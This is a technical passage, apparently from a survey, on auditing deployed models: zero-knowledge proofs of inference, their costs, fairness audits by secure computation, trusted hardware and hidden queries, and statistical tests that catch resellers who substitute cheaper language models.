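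This check also works modulo the prime, so a false pair that appears exactly as many times as the prime adds nothing to the sum. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's system makes about 700 billion look-ups, far more than its prime. It therefore divides the look-ups into groups smaller than the prime and keeps separate counts for each group.

Softmax can take up most of the proving time. It accounted for 56–64% in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which tested language models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 512 tokens. Language models use softmax in attention, a step that compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of softmax values. *NanoZK* (2026) also found attention to be the bottleneck. A typical credit-scoring model has no attention step, so its proofs don't require this extra time.

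### Matrix products and sumcheck

The large matrix products in the zkLLMPoT tests took only 4 to 6 seconds, even though such products make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a simple circuit would have to include every one. With the sumcheck protocol, the prover multiplies the matrices in the ordinary way and then proves that the result is correct. The extra work is roughly proportional to the number of entries, about 17 million in each matrix.

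The toy lender's score, 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18, is a sum of two products, so it can show how sumcheck works:

1. The two weights define a line that passes through 3 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, which is w(x) = 3 − x. The applicant's data, 4 and 3, define a(x) = 4 − x.
2. The lender multiplies the two and sends the applicant the result, g(x) = x² − 7x + 12. The applicant checks that g(0) + g(1) = 12 + 6 = 18.
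3. The applicant picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 2.
4. The lender opens its commitment at 5 to show that w(5) = −2. The applicant calculates a(5) = −1 and checks that the product is 2.

To claim a score of 20, the lender would have to send a different polynomial, such as x² − 5x + 12, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. This polynomial equals 12 at 5, so the last check fails. As in Artemis, a random point almost always exposes a wrong polynomial, because a real system chooses the point from billions of possibilities or more. In this simple form, g(x) reveals the weights, so zero-knowledge versions add random masks.

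Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. To check a whole matrix at once, the verifier asks for a random combination of its entries, which is also a long sum.

### Memory and fixed costs

A proof has to account for every layer's results, which an ordinary program can discard once it has used them. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves one step of fine-tuning, a limited form of further training. For a model with 7 billion weights, the step uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the system handles one layer at a time.

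With 13 billion weights and a long input, the same system needed 45 gigabytes, more than a 40-gigabyte card holds. On an 80-gigabyte card it finished in 327 seconds. Data transfers took at most 8% of the proving time in the tests that measured them. A shortage of memory is therefore more likely to stop a proof than to slow it down. Sable saves memory by recalculating many values instead of storing them.

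The time some steps take doesn't depend on the input's length. For the model with 7 billion weights, opening the commitment to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short input and 54.6 for the long one. The provider also has to commit to the weights once, which in *zkLLMPoT* took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for 13 billion.

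Faster chips may help less than their makers' tests suggest, because no single operation takes up most of the proving time in every system. Commitments took 56% of the proving time in ZKTorch, but commitments and openings together took less than 6% in another system that Xia and colleagues measured. If an operation takes a quarter of the time, making it instantaneous would still leave the other three quarters. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerator designs, and only three came with tests on machine learning, all on image-recognition networks.

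### Slow to prove, quick to check

The verifier has much less to do, because it checks relations at a few random points and never runs the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a language model with 7 billion weights. Generating the proof took 388.3 seconds, checking it took 2.36 seconds, and the proof was 183 kilobytes.

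Other designs make proving faster but give the verifier more work. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That is acceptable for an auditor but awkward for an applicant checking the proof on a phone.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that is much faster because it checks only part of the computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens the values and weights along a path through the network. Each proof therefore discloses some of the weights, and an error elsewhere in the network can go unnoticed.

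### The integer model is the one to audit

Rounding a model's weights to integers can change its decisions. Suppose the toy lender's original weights were 2.6 and 2.4, and it rounded them to 3 and 2. An applicant with an income of 1 and 8 years in the job scores 21.8 with the original weights and gets the loan, but scores only 19 with the rounded weights and doesn't get it.

The rounding also shifted importance from years in the job to income. If women in the lender's area earn less than men but stay longer in their jobs, the integer model will tend to approve fewer of them than the unrounded model would. A fairness audit therefore has to test the integer model, which the lender commits to and uses for real decisions.

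Keeping more digits reduces the problem. If the lender multiplied the weights and pass mark by 10 before converting them to integers, the weights would be 26 and 24 and the pass mark 200, and the applicant would pass with 218. But larger numbers need larger tables or more steps, which makes proofs slower.

Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error in current toolkits at up to 0.1%, enough to move a score of 20.01 below the pass mark. They advise checking this error against the precision the regulation requires. In ExpProof, converting to integers reduced accuracy by about 1%.

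Language models can change more when converted to integers. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, with the original. Both versions gave the highest probability to the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The integer versions of two related models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics. Similar average scores don't guarantee the same answer for every applicant, so an auditor would still have to test the integer version on loan decisions.

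### Proving times by model size

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Later systems were often tested on GPT-2, a smaller model. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved one pass through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds without a graphics card. DeepProve, which proves all the tokens of a reply together, reached 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2.

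Two systems published in November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose leaderboard score Meta had taken from a different version. Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token.

| System and model | Weights | What was proved | Time per proof | Hardware | Weights hidden? |
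|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL, logistic regression (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 110 | One decision | 0.61 seconds | Apple M4 Pro | Yes |
| EZKL, credit network (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 7,800 | One decision | 0.74 seconds | Apple M4 Pro | Yes |
| EZKL, MobileNet v2 (Scaramuzza and colleagues) | 3.5 million | One image | 7.8 seconds | Apple M4 Pro | Yes |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 124 million | One pass, probably over 32 tokens | 21.8 seconds | Server processor | Yes |
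| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 card | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The covered operations of one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds | One A100 card | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 card | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | The next token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | One H100 card | Yes |

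The rows aren't directly comparable because the hardware, the length of the text and the statement being proved all differ. Measurements of the same system can also differ. Xia and colleagues measured a proving time of 47.8 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of text, about an eighth of the 388.3 seconds mentioned earlier. They count one-off set-up separately, which may explain part of the difference.

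The MobileNet figure is a poor guide to how proof times grow with model size. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested five versions of MobileNet, and all took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds, although the largest does about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. EZKL had padded all five circuits to the same size.

Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token. Part of the difference comes from Sable's newer graphics card, and Sable also doesn't hide the weights. But FlashProve does hide them, and it takes about as long per token and weight in use as Sable does on models that use all their weights. This suggests that hiding the weights is not the main reason proofs take so long.

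Relative to running the model, proving also takes less time for large models than for tiny ones. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. For FlashProve, the factor is 70 to 95, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

#### What the two newest systems leave out

Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs. A lender that issued a million proofs a year would reach that number in about a week. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. A provider using FlashProve needs a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts in batches of 24.

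By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. That could be enough for a lender whose model answers with a single word, "approve" or "refuse". For longer replies, FlashProve has an optional check of every token, but that check doesn't cover random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable's proofs cover every token, the stopping rule and any random sampling.

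### Two figures for OATH

Published running times for OATH seem to contradict each other. Franzese and colleagues report 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million weights, while Zhang and colleagues report a proving time of 343,000 seconds for a network with only 62,000 weights.

The 9.7 seconds is the average time per query that Franzese and colleagues calculated for work the clients don't see, assuming a million queries. That work includes 7,600 proofs for sampled decisions and 10,358 for the calibration data. At 535 seconds each, these 17,958 proofs take about 9.6 million seconds, nearly all of the total time.

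The 343,000 seconds is the total for a million queries to the smaller network, or 0.34 seconds per query, and it matches a figure in Franzese and colleagues' results. About 230,000 of those seconds go to answering clients, at 0.23 seconds per query. Counted the same way, the larger network needs 9.98 million seconds, about 29 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues' own system took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. The digits match OATH's total by coincidence, and the two figures cover different work. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only the weights, so a lender would still have to prove its decisions to clients. OATH's total includes the answers and the audit of a million decisions. Both OATH totals are estimates.

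### A budget for a million decisions a year

A lender with a million decisions a year could prove every one or, as in OATH, prove a random sample of 7,600. The table below shows the machine time for each option, using the times per proof above. It leaves out the proofs that certify the model, which the lender needs either way, and OATH's checks that the records match what applicants received.

| Model | Time per proof | A million proofs | 7,600 proofs |
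|---|---|---|---|
| Credit network, 7,800 weights | 0.74 seconds | 8.6 days | 94 minutes |
| Image network, 42.5 million weights (estimate) | 535 seconds | 17 years | 47 days |
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | 25 years | 71 days |
| Sable, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | 2.9 years | 8 days |
| FlashProve, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds | 107 days | 19 hours |

With the credit network, the lender can easily produce a proof for every applicant. The proofs would keep one desktop computer busy for less than nine days a year, or about two weeks including the half second or so per audit that Scaramuzza and colleagues' software spends starting programs and passing files around. Fewer than two applications arrive per minute on average, and the computer could handle more than 40. Proving only a sample of decisions would save little money and leave most applicants without a proof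 of their own decision.

For the image network, proving every decision would take 17 machines a full year, while proving the sample would take one machine less than seven weeks. The proofs don't depend on one another, so the lender can spread either job over several machines, but a refused applicant might still have to wait nine minutes for a proof.

The time sampling takes also depends on how many decisions the auditor happens to draw. Scaramuzza and colleagues ran the credit network on 300 inputs three times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving each decision. They report an average of 4.8 microseconds per decision, less than the model takes to run without any proof, so the sample evidently contained no decisions. With 900 inputs in total, the chance of this is about 41%. Over a long period, the average would be about 740 microseconds per decision.

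At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for a proof covering 4,096 tokens, a lender that used a large language model would pay $64,000 to prove a million decisions, or about $490 for 7,600. FlashProve would suit a secret model better, but its time of about 9 seconds per proof is an average over a full batch of 24, which takes nearly four minutes. The lender would therefore have to collect applications before generating the proofs, and each applicant would receive the decision first and the proof later.

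## Audits by joint computation, trusted hardware or hidden queries

To use zero-knowledge proofs, the lender must express its model as a circuit, and it usually sees the audit data when it makes the proof. Other audits avoid one or both of these drawbacks. In a joint computation, the lender and the auditor calculate the approval gap together without the lender revealing its model or the auditor revealing its data. Trusted hardware runs the model in a protected area of a processor and signs a statement of what it ran. With hidden queries, the lender answers a large pool of questions without learning which answers count. Statistical tests compare a service's answers with those of the model it is supposed to use.

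| Method | What the provider must do | Whom or what to trust | Tied to the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | Run a protocol with the auditor | In many schemes, that the parties don't collude | Only if later decisions are checked against the certified model's hash |
| Trusted hardware | Run the model on special processors | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Yes, if clients check a signed statement with each answer |
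| Hidden queries | Answer a pool of questions much larger than the audit set | The auditor's source of check answers | Partly, if the check answers come from the live service |
| Statistical tests | Nothing | A genuine source of reference answers | They test the live service, but only on the queries sent |

### Joint computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets while learning nothing else. Many versions rely on secret sharing. Suppose a regulator and a lender want to know how many of three applicants are women, but no applicant wants to reveal their sex to either. Each applicant has a code, 1 for a woman or 0 for a man. The applicant sends the regulator a random whole number from 0 to 100 and sends the lender the code minus that number, adding 101 if the result is negative.

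| Applicant | Code | Regulator's share | Lender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 87 |

Each share by itself is a random number. The regulator's shares add up to 132, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 101, and the lender's add up to 173, which leaves 72. Those remainders add up to 103, which leaves 2, the number of women. The regulator and lender can add shares without communicating, but they have to communicate to multiply two secret numbers, and running a model takes a great many multiplications.

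*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) applied joint computation to fairness audits. Applicants give the regulator their ordinary data and split the record of their sex or race into two shares, one for the regulator and one for the lender. For linear models on five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, certification took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds on a laptop, excluding preparation the two sides can do in advance.

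The certificate limits the covariance between group membership and the model's score. This covariance measures whether scores tend to be higher in one group. The certificate is quick to compute partly because it doesn't count approvals. A lender could therefore lower the covariance by shrinking all the model's weights, without changing any decision, as with FairZK's bound. Kilbertus and colleagues noticed that one of their own training methods met the constraint just by shrinking the weights.

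The joint computation also gives the regulator a hash of the certified weights. A refused applicant can then ask for a check, in which the lender and the regulator jointly recompute the hash and the decision. The hash matches only if the lender enters the certified model, in which case the applicant learns whether that model would have refused them too.

Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the lender and the regulator follow the protocol and don't collude. If they pooled their shares, they could read everyone's sex or race. The audit also depends on people agreeing to share their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) studies how acceptable users find joint computation for this purpose. If refused applicants were less willing to take part than others, the result would be distorted, as with missing hashes in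 OATH.

#### Checking the model at every decision

*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) extended the check to every decision. The provider enters its model and the regulator enters secret test data into a joint computation, from which the regulator learns only whether the model passed and what its hash is. The regulator signs the hash together with the tolerance and the definition of fairness. The provider and the client then compute each later decision jointly. The client receives the decision and the hash of the model that made it, and compares this hash with the signed one.

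The scheme is secure against a provider that departs from the protocol, but it assumes that clients and the regulator follow it. Segal and colleagues estimate that hashing the model adds about 25% to the computation for each decision. They counted about 48 logic operations per bit of the weights for the hash, and 191 for using the weights in the model. The estimate excludes the much larger overhead of making each decision by joint computation.

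In return, the provider never sees the client's data. That could suit a medical service, but a lender normally has to identify borrowers and check their income, so it would take on the overhead without being able to use the secrecy.

Segal and colleagues tested the fairness check on six datasets and could certify models on only three, even when they allowed groups' error rates to differ by up to 0.1. On the other three, the sample was too small or the difference was too large. Keeping the test data secret doesn't reduce the sample size an audit needs.

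They also propose a test for when the provider already knows the data. The regulator randomly alters each case, for instance by changing an image slightly, which may expose a model that has memorised the originals. This works only if fair and unfair models respond differently to the altered cases, which the researchers observed in experiments but couldn't prove in general. Testing on a fresh sample doesn't require this assumption.

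#### How long the computation takes

The time an audit takes depends heavily on how many parties take part and how much they distrust one another. In *PrivFair*, Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022) timed audits between two parties and among three servers. The stricter versions of the protocol also withstand parties that break its rules.

| Audit | Two parties, rules followed | Two parties, rules may be broken | Three servers, rules followed | Three servers, rules may be broken |
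|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model with 47 weights, 200 applicants | 3.3 seconds | 239 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Image network with 1.48 million weights, 56 images | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours | 30 seconds | 199 seconds |

The three-server versions are much faster, but they are secure only if at most one server is dishonest. In the two-party versions, each side needs to trust only itself.

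Running time grows in proportion to the number of cases, so an audit of the credit model on 10,000 applicants would take about 3.3 hours in the strict two-party version and just over 5 minutes with three servers. The strict two-party version took nearly 13 minutes per image for the image network. EZKL proved the output of a network with more than twice as many weights in 7.8 seconds, though on different hardware.

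Joint computation can still be the better choice when audit data are scarce. PrivFair keeps the sample secret, so the auditor can reuse it for other lenders or for the same lender's next model. But each published result reveals a little about the sample, so the auditor should limit how often a lender can repeat the audit.

PrivFair doesn't tie the audit result to the deployed model. Even its strict versions only ensure that the parties compute correctly on the inputs they provide, so the lender could enter a fair model that it never uses. Pentyala and colleagues suggest combining their audit with Segal and colleagues' certificates.

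#### Audits long after the decision

Several banks might want to train a credit model together without showing one another their customers' records. To explain a decision later, or trace it to bad training data, an auditor needs inputs from all of them, and any bank could substitute different data.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a framework that prevents this. Training produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the training data to the model. When a client gets a decision, the receipt grows to include the client's input and the result. The client keeps the receipt and can later request an audit, in which a joint computation checks that every party has entered what it originally used. The schemes by Kilbertus and colleagues and by Segal and colleagues don't cover the training data.

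The input check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives Lycklama and colleagues tested, but it requires at least one honest party in each joint computation. If a bank breaks off the protocol to stop an audit, the others learn which bank did it, and a regulator could treat that as a refusal to cooperate.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, needs no circuit, because it runs the lender's model as an ordinary program. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor, from which the chip derives a key for signing, and publishes a certificate for that key. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the owner of the machine can't read the data in it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how outsiders can then find out what is running:

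1. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the operating system to the program that runs the model.
2. The chip signs these hashes along with a random number from the person checking, which shows that the statement is new. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The person checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software they are willing to trust.
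4. The lender and the auditor send in the weights and the audit data, both encrypted, and the enclave returns only the result.

A hash means little unless someone knows which software it belongs to. The source code should therefore be open, and anyone who builds the program from it should get exactly the same file, but the weights can stay secret.

#### From the audit to the served model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure covering both the audit and the answers users later receive. An enclave runs the auditor's test on the model and signs a statement containing the overall result and the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When the model is later deployed, it also runs in an enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the log before accepting any questions. Each answer comes with a signed statement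 that links the question and the answer to the model and its audit result.

An applicant can check such a statement almost instantly. But as with commitments, the enclave has to contain everything that affects the decision, including the pass mark, and it should sign the final decision.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their enclaves couldn't use graphics cards, which made the model very slow:

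| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics card without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues report a factor of 21.7 for their prototype, but that figure compares the cores without an enclave to the card. They expect a version with suitable graphics cards to reduce the factor to about 5.

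These figures matter little to a typical lender, whose credit model is small enough to run quickly without a graphics card.

#### Protected graphics cards

More recent systems extend the protection to the graphics card. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 card and produces attestations for training, quantising and testing language models, and for whole chat sessions. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and training reads them in random order from a disk that the provider controls. The system therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the hashes so that the result doesn't depend on the order.

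This added less than 11% to the time of common operations. The researchers said they aimed for a low overhead compared with other work in the same protected environment, so the figure may not include the overhead of the protection itself. Trask and colleagues report that NVIDIA put that overhead at less than 5% in 2023. Even if both apply, the total is at most about 17%, whereas making a FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model.

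#### Deployments

Some companies already offer such services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft Azure, which runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question). A client can therefore check the software and the system prompt as well as the model's weights.

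Trask and colleagues report a different use, which aimed to keep the test questions secret. An outside evaluator, AVERI, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had processed before. The questions and the model's weights went into an enclave on Google's cloud, and AVERI never received the weights. Because Google couldn't read the questions, it couldn't train a later model on them, so AVERI could use them again.

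The pilot fell short of the ideal. Each side was supposed to inspect the other's code, with trade secrets redacted and an automatic check that the redacted parts couldn't send data out. But Gemini relies on proprietary components, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google owned the model, hosted the machine and ran the service that checked the attestation. The enclave closed after the test, and nothing linked the tested model to the one Google serves to the public. Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

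#### Whom the auditor has to trust

An audit in an enclave relies on trust in the chip maker instead of a mathematical assumption. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could sign a false statement about any model, and the maker could do the same to help the lender. The audit can run on chips from several makers, so that each client can choose which maker to trust. But then the weights and the audit data are on several makers' chips, and a flaw in any of them can expose both.

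Researchers published physical attacks on trusted hardware in 2025. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, as many designs do. That is reasonable for a customer worried about other users of the same cloud, but in an audit the lender is under suspicion and may own the machine. An auditor should therefore ask for the enclave to run at an independent data centre and reject attestations from chips or software versions with known flaws.

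### Hidden queries

If the provider won't produce proofs or use special hardware, the auditor may have to rely on the answers it sends. A provider that knows which queries belong to the audit needs to change very few of them. Suppose the audit set contains 200 men and 200 women, the true gap is 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.05. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough to hide the excess of 0.01. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number is at least

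(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up. If only 40 of the 400 people belonged to a minority, one change would do.

The auditor can include check queries, for which it already knows the model's answer. If the provider changes m of n answers and there are k check queries, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the provider doesn't recognise a check query. With two changes in 400 answers and q = 0.8, five check queries catch the provider 2% of the time and 50 catch it 18% of the time.

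The known answers can come from paid human raters or from the lender's public service. Only the public service links the audit to the deployed model, since raters can say what the right decision would be but not what the lender's model decides. However, the lender might recognise an application it has already received. The auditor could keep this from revealing which answers it knows by drawing the whole audit from past applications. The lender has decided all of them and doesn't know which applicants have shown the auditor their decision letters.

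#### Retrieving answers in secret

R²esPIR, a protocol by Godinot and colleagues, makes cheating harder by hiding the audit set in a larger pool. The auditor and the provider agree on the pool, and the provider records the model's answer for every case in it and commits to the list. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry without revealing which one.

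Suppose the provider's list of answers is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 0, 0 separately and sends them to the provider, which cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted zeros. The encryption lets the provider multiply each encrypted number by the matching answer and add the results without decrypting anything. The sum is an encryption of 0, the second answer, which only the auditor can read.

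The commitment prevents the provider from changing its list once the queries start. With a list of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took about a millisecond. The provider has to run its model on the whole pool, but doesn't have to alter the model or build a circuit.

#### What the larger pool changes

The provider now has to change answers throughout the pool without knowing which will count. Godinot and colleagues' main theorem gives a number of changes that lets it pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

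m = (gap − tolerance + √(2 · ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min,

again rounded up. Here n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set and N_min its size in the pool. The square root is a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the pool.

They call this a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but they prove only that this many changes are enough. A provider might succeed with fewer, especially if it is willing to risk failing.

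Suppose the 400 queries in the example come from a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The theorem then guarantees a 95% chance of passing only if the provider has a margin of about 0.21. The tolerance is 0.05, so the provider can't get that guarantee even by removing the whole gap. The table compares the provider's options, again with q = 0.8. The chances of passing the gap test assume approval rates near one half.

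| What the provider does | Answers changed | Chance of passing the gap test | Caught by 5 check queries | Caught by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 queries and hides the excess | 2 of 400 | Certain | 2% | 18% |
| Doesn't know them, reduces the pool's gap to 0.05 | 10 of 2,000 | About half | 2% | 18% |
| Doesn't know them, removes the whole gap | 60 of 2,000 | About three quarters | 11% | 70% |

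Detection depends on the share of answers that the provider changes, and the larger pool alone doesn't increase that share. Ten changes in 2,000 are as hard to find as two in 400. With the larger pool, though, the provider can no longer be sure of passing, and it must change a larger share to improve its chances. A sample of 400 is also so noisy that the same provider would pass about four times in ten without changing any answers.

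In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, the provider tried to hide half of its gap. They tested seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and calculated detection rates from the formulas above. With 50 check queries, the rates were as follows in three of them:

| Data and groups | Provider knows the audit set | Audit set hidden in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
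| Credit card clients, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the number of detections when detection was rare, because in the calculation the provider removes its whole gap instead of half of it. In all seven cases, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so removing the whole gap was the most the provider could do. A provider willing to take more risk would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

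In the data on hateful posts, the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool and the gap was tiny, so very few changes were needed. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large pool and a balanced audit set. The pool also has to resemble the lender's real applicants, because the lender knows everyone in it and could treat them better than other people.

They suggest a stronger alternative, in which the provider runs a committed model on encrypted queries that it cannot read. This would remove the need for a pool, but running a model on encrypted data takes far more computation.

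### Statistical tests of the served model

Some audits need no cooperation from the company being audited. If a company sells access to a well-known language model, a customer can compare the service's answers with the genuine model's. Resellers have a reason to cheat because they can charge for an expensive model and pass the questions to a cheap one.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. The customer therefore has to compare distributions of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. One measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.

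Suppose an auditor asks for a random digit and scores the similarity of two answers as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The genuine model answers 3 90% of the time and 7 otherwise, while the service gives each half the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.82. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the service, and also for one genuine answer and one from the service. The difference is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the two sources were identical, it would be 0, apart from chance.

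*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports such tests on three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed significantly from those of the official versions on a mathematics test and a science test. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify an honest service, because the test covers only the questions asked.

#### Switching in the middle of a conversation

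*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that use the genuine model for the first half of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so later messages cost the most. In eight-exchange conversations, switching after the fourth exchange cut the reseller's costs by 52–61%.

Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing style and set it to raise a false alarm in about 5% of honest cases. It was much less reliable after a switch, because the cheaper model imitated the style of the earlier answers:

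| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

Training the classifier on switched conversations raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but didn't improve detection of MiniMax M3, a model missing from the training data.

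Test questions, such as requests for random numbers, detected every substitute even after a switch. But they also raised false alarms, because a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers. When asked for a random digit, one version of the open model Gemma gave 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation and 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. When the reference answers came from new conversations, the random-number questions flagged a genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long sessions. Model Equality Testing rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55% of attempts.

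Many test questions are also easy to recognise. A simple classifier identified 98% of the test questions from several common families and wrongly flagged 1% of real user requests. A dishonest reseller could send the test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work either, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

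#### Comparing answers to the same conversation

In Tian's LINEUP test, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model at each step, gets four replies, and ranks them together with the reseller's reply by how typical each is of the claimed model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. Coming last once is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but an honest reseller would come last four times in a row in only 1 of 625 sessions.

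With four such comparisons, LINEUP detected 81% of sessions with a substitute and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest ones. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The questions are ordinary parts of a conversation, so the reseller can't tell it is being audited. The auditor must use the same settings as the reseller, because a different level of randomness or reasoning effort can look like a different model.

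Tian also tested a version that measures similarity with a separate language-processing model, and it detected every substitute.

#### Testing a lender

All these tests need access to the genuine model. Outsiders have no official copy of a lender's secret model, but the auditor can record the decisions it receives during the audit and use them as the reference when it later has ordinary-looking clients submit the same applications.

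If the lender's model involves no randomness, the comparison is simpler than for a language model, because a single different decision on identical data shows that something has changed. The change may only be an authorised update or a new credit bureau report, so the lender should have a chance to explain it.

Matching decisions are weaker evidence. The repeated queries can miss a change that affects few applicants, and a lender that kept the audit queries could look up its old answers and return them again. If it altered its answers during the audit, it only has to alter them the same way again.

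## Faults and choices that a valid proof does not reveal

The certificate can mislead people even if the auditor drew a fresh sample after the lender committed to its model, the fairness proof verified, and every applicant received a valid proof of inference. The proof software may accept false statements, the lender may have chosen or altered the model in ways the audit doesn't measure, and the lender's staff may make decisions that differ from the model's.

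### Faults in the proof software

A circuit is a list of equations that the prover's secret numbers must satisfy. If a developer leaves one out, a number that should have only one correct value can take several, and the prover can choose any of them. Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained.

In a division, for example, the lender supplies the quotient and the remainder, and the circuit checks that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, gives the original number. Suppose the toy lender uses the more precise weights 26 and 24 and then divides the score by 10. An applicant with an income of 1 and 8 years in the job scores 218. The correct quotient is 21, with a remainder of 8, so the applicant clears the pass mark of 20. But 19 × 10 + 28 is also 218. Unless the circuit also checks that the remainder is between 0 and 9, the lender can prove a score of 19 and refuse the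 loan. The proof hides the remainder, so nobody who checks the proof can see that the remainder is too large.

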